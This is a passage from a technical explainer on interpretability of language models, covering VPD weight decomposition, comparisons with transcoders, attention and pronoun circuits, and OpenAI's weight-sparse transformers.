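| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

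The 205 subcomponents correspond to the fourth row. With only those, the model gives the correct token about 21 per cent less probability, on geometric average, than the original model. Random masks do better because, on average, they leave half of each unneeded subcomponent in place.

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered about 10 per cent of the compute when it replaced a single layer, while these figures come from replacing every attention and MLP matrix. The two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison means little, even though it looks very good for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues could have made the fourth row nearly perfect by training on it directly, but chose not to because a decomposition can score well on that test without being a good one, as the lookup table does.

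The result is less favourable when an adversary searches for damaging masks, even though it masks only parts that VPD marked as at least partly unneeded. After 20 search steps, the output's KL divergence from the original model's was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would diverge by at most about 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked model was confidently wrong.

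Some vulnerability is acceptable because, in a model with superposition, many inactive circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out. An adversary could keep only the noise that pushes one way, but most people would still say that the model isn't using those circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same r for a subcomponent on all 128 texts in a test batch, so that it couldn't fit its masks to the noise in a single text. Harmless noise is therefore a less convincing explanation for the damage at 160 steps. The researchers suspect that much better robustness is possible, but they don't know how much a decomposition needs before its explanations of single prompts can be combined into an account of the whole model.

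### Does VPD always find the same pieces?

VPD seems to resist feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied its capacity from half to four times the original, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their capacity.

The researchers also checked whether single units in a small dictionary had several close matches in a larger one. 57 per cent of transcoder features did, but only 2.7 per cent of VPD subcomponents. The VPD figure is less impressive than it seems, because VPD subcomponents rarely have even one close match in another run, so few could have several.

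VPD's subcomponents also vary with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in a run with a different seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, where both directions have to match. Standard single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored slightly lower than VPD, so the training objective may explain much of the difference between VPD and standard transcoders.

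Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, every run might find about 7,000 parts without any particular list of parts being special. SAEs have the same problem, and decomposing weights instead of activations has not removed it.

### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. VPD raised the loss less than single-layer and cross-layer transcoders at the same level of sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or total active parameters.

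However, VPD was trained on the model's final output, while each transcoder was trained to reproduce MLP outputs. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, one set of single-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but in normal use, a transcoder in a later layer reads activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted. Used this way, they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on distorted activations did badly on undistorted ones, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each MLP separately. VPD raised the loss by between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition.

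VPD's parts still work when the parts around them change, as we would expect if they correspond to separate pieces of the model's computation. This is a better argument for VPD than its accuracy for its size, where it has no simple advantage.

VPD subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Researchers gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the inactive one. Subcomponents scored about the same as features from standard transcoders and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. This held only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, and the test doesn't measure what the units do.

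### One piece across several attention heads

VPD's clearest contribution is in attention layers, which attribution graphs usually leave frozen. Attention heads divide a layer's matrices into blocks, but a subcomponent can extend across all the blocks. If x_t and x_s are the inputs at two positions, a head's score for attending from t to s is approximately

Σ_c Σ_c′ (x_t · v_c) (u_cᵀ R u_c′) (v_c′ · x_s).

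Here c indexes the query subcomponents and c′ indexes the key subcomponents, u_c and u_c′ are the portions that belong to this head, and R depends on the distance between the positions. Each term is one query-key pair's contribution. The model's second attention layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

One of the six heads in this layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Most of the other heads also attend to recent tokens, and VPD traces this to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which the model needs on nearly every token. Their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing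 any other query subcomponent had almost no effect.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pairing makes the heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text, some a few tokens back and one much further back. The function looks distributed over heads, but it can be described briefly in terms of the weights.

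In a third, more selective behaviour, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", and interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", mainly in one head. They also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the behaviour is a heuristic that does not take grammar into account.

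These results explain where the heads attend better than what information they move. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read somewhat different information from those tokens, but the measured differences from random matrices were small.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted new importance values for this one prediction, using both random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents, with two main paths.

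The first path starts at "princess". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to female names and words about women, though one of them also responds to some unrelated scientific text. In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent picks up this information, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost", where it raises the logit of "her". The information reaches "lost" because the layer routinely copies from recent tokens, not because it attends specifically to gendered nouns. Removing the output subcomponent from the original model changed the top prediction to "his".

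The second path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to this verb and raise the logits of pronouns that could follow it, while the first path supplies the gender.

When the researchers repeated the search and tested it only by removing all the unneeded subcomponents together, they found a circuit of just six subcomponents. These six follow almost exactly the same two paths and give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, so this would be an excellent circuit by the usual measure of faithfulness. But when the adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-subcomponent circuit.

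The small circuit is enough to produce "her", but it leaves out whatever keeps the rest of the model from producing something else. The small circuit for "The prince lost" also has six subcomponents, and running only those on the princess prompt makes the model predict "his". Male pronouns seem to be the default, so keeping the model from producing something else may involve overriding that default with the information from "princess". The larger circuits for the two prompts share 95 subcomponents.

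A second example partly answers the objection that the adversary tests mixtures of weights that never occur in the real model. Given "< u , v", the model should close the bracket, and it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents for this task from the original model cut that to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But when the researchers ran only the subcomponents in the bracket circuit, removing the same ones left the probability at almost exactly 1. Running a circuit in isolation can therefore hide a dependence that an ordinary ablation of the full model reveals.

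This is a serious problem for many of the small circuits in the literature, because most circuit searches also ablate everything outside the circuit at once. These searches may still have found the right paths, since the six subcomponents were among the most important of the 150. But the size of such a circuit seems to be a poor estimate of how much computation goes into a prediction.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150. They also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them. An MLP still has 3,072 neurons between the subcomponents of its first matrix and those of its second, and each neuron can combine many subcomponents nonlinearly. In a rough measurement, most pairs of subcomponents appeared to interact little at the neurons. VPD doesn't yet explain the step that SAE features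 leave out, but it could eventually do so if this result holds up.

### Editing the weights by hand

If we know what a subcomponent does, we should be able to predict how changing it will affect the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon but mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

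The manual edit worked without any training. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, disturbed nearby text less than the edit did when trained on 10 examples, but it disturbed the rest of the dataset more. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. This kind of edit is also easy. A rough label was enough, as it was with the gender features in Pythia-70M.

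### Training a model to have simpler parts

VPD is designed to separate computations that ordinary training has mixed together. Researchers can also train a model so that its computations are more separate from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes models similar to GPT-2 that were trained on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix were set to zero, and fewer weights were kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This discourages superposition, because reading a variable spread over many dimensions takes many weights.

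To test whether sparse weights made the models easier to understand, the researchers used 20 simple coding tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a set loss when they replaced the activations outside it with their averages. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on general code.

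One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The circuit uses only those two neurons, one attention head and five dimensions of the residual stream. It still works when the rest of the model is ablated, and removing it makes the model fail at the task.

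This is a complete chain of describable steps, the kind researchers had hoped to find in ordinary models. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. More text without brackets lowers the average, so the researchers predicted that long inputs would cause mistakes, and they did. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

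The pruning still ablates everything outside the circuit at once, the same test that reduced the "her" circuit to six subcomponents. Nobody has reported whether these circuits would stay as small under VPD's adversarial masks. The removal tests are reassuring for the quotation-mark circuit, but they don't check combinations of only some of the parts outside it.

### What sparse models say about ordinary ones

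Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware is inefficient with scattered nonzero weights. For a model of fixed size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

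The results show that a transformer can do some next-token prediction with small circuits that people can read, but not that an ordinary transformer with the same loss does it the same way. The sparsity limit rules out solutions that need many connections, which may be the kind ordinary training usually produces. There was the same uncertainty about whether GPT-2 retrained to have sparse attention works like the original. The tasks were also chosen to be simple. Closing a string, for example, follows a clear rule, unlike predicting the next word of a news article.

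To connect the two kinds of model, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, they added a "bridge", a pair of learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewarded both accurate translation and good predictions when the combined network switched from one model to the other partway through.

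If the bridges work, researchers can find a variable in the sparse model, change it and translate the change into the dense model. In early tests, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction. This suggests that related information in the dense model affects its output. But a bridge is a learned translation, much like an SAE, and the dense model could respond correctly to the translated signal even if it computes that signal differently from the sparse model. A stronger test would be to predict a new mistake from the sparse circuit, as the researchers did for nested brackets, and check whether the dense model makes it too.
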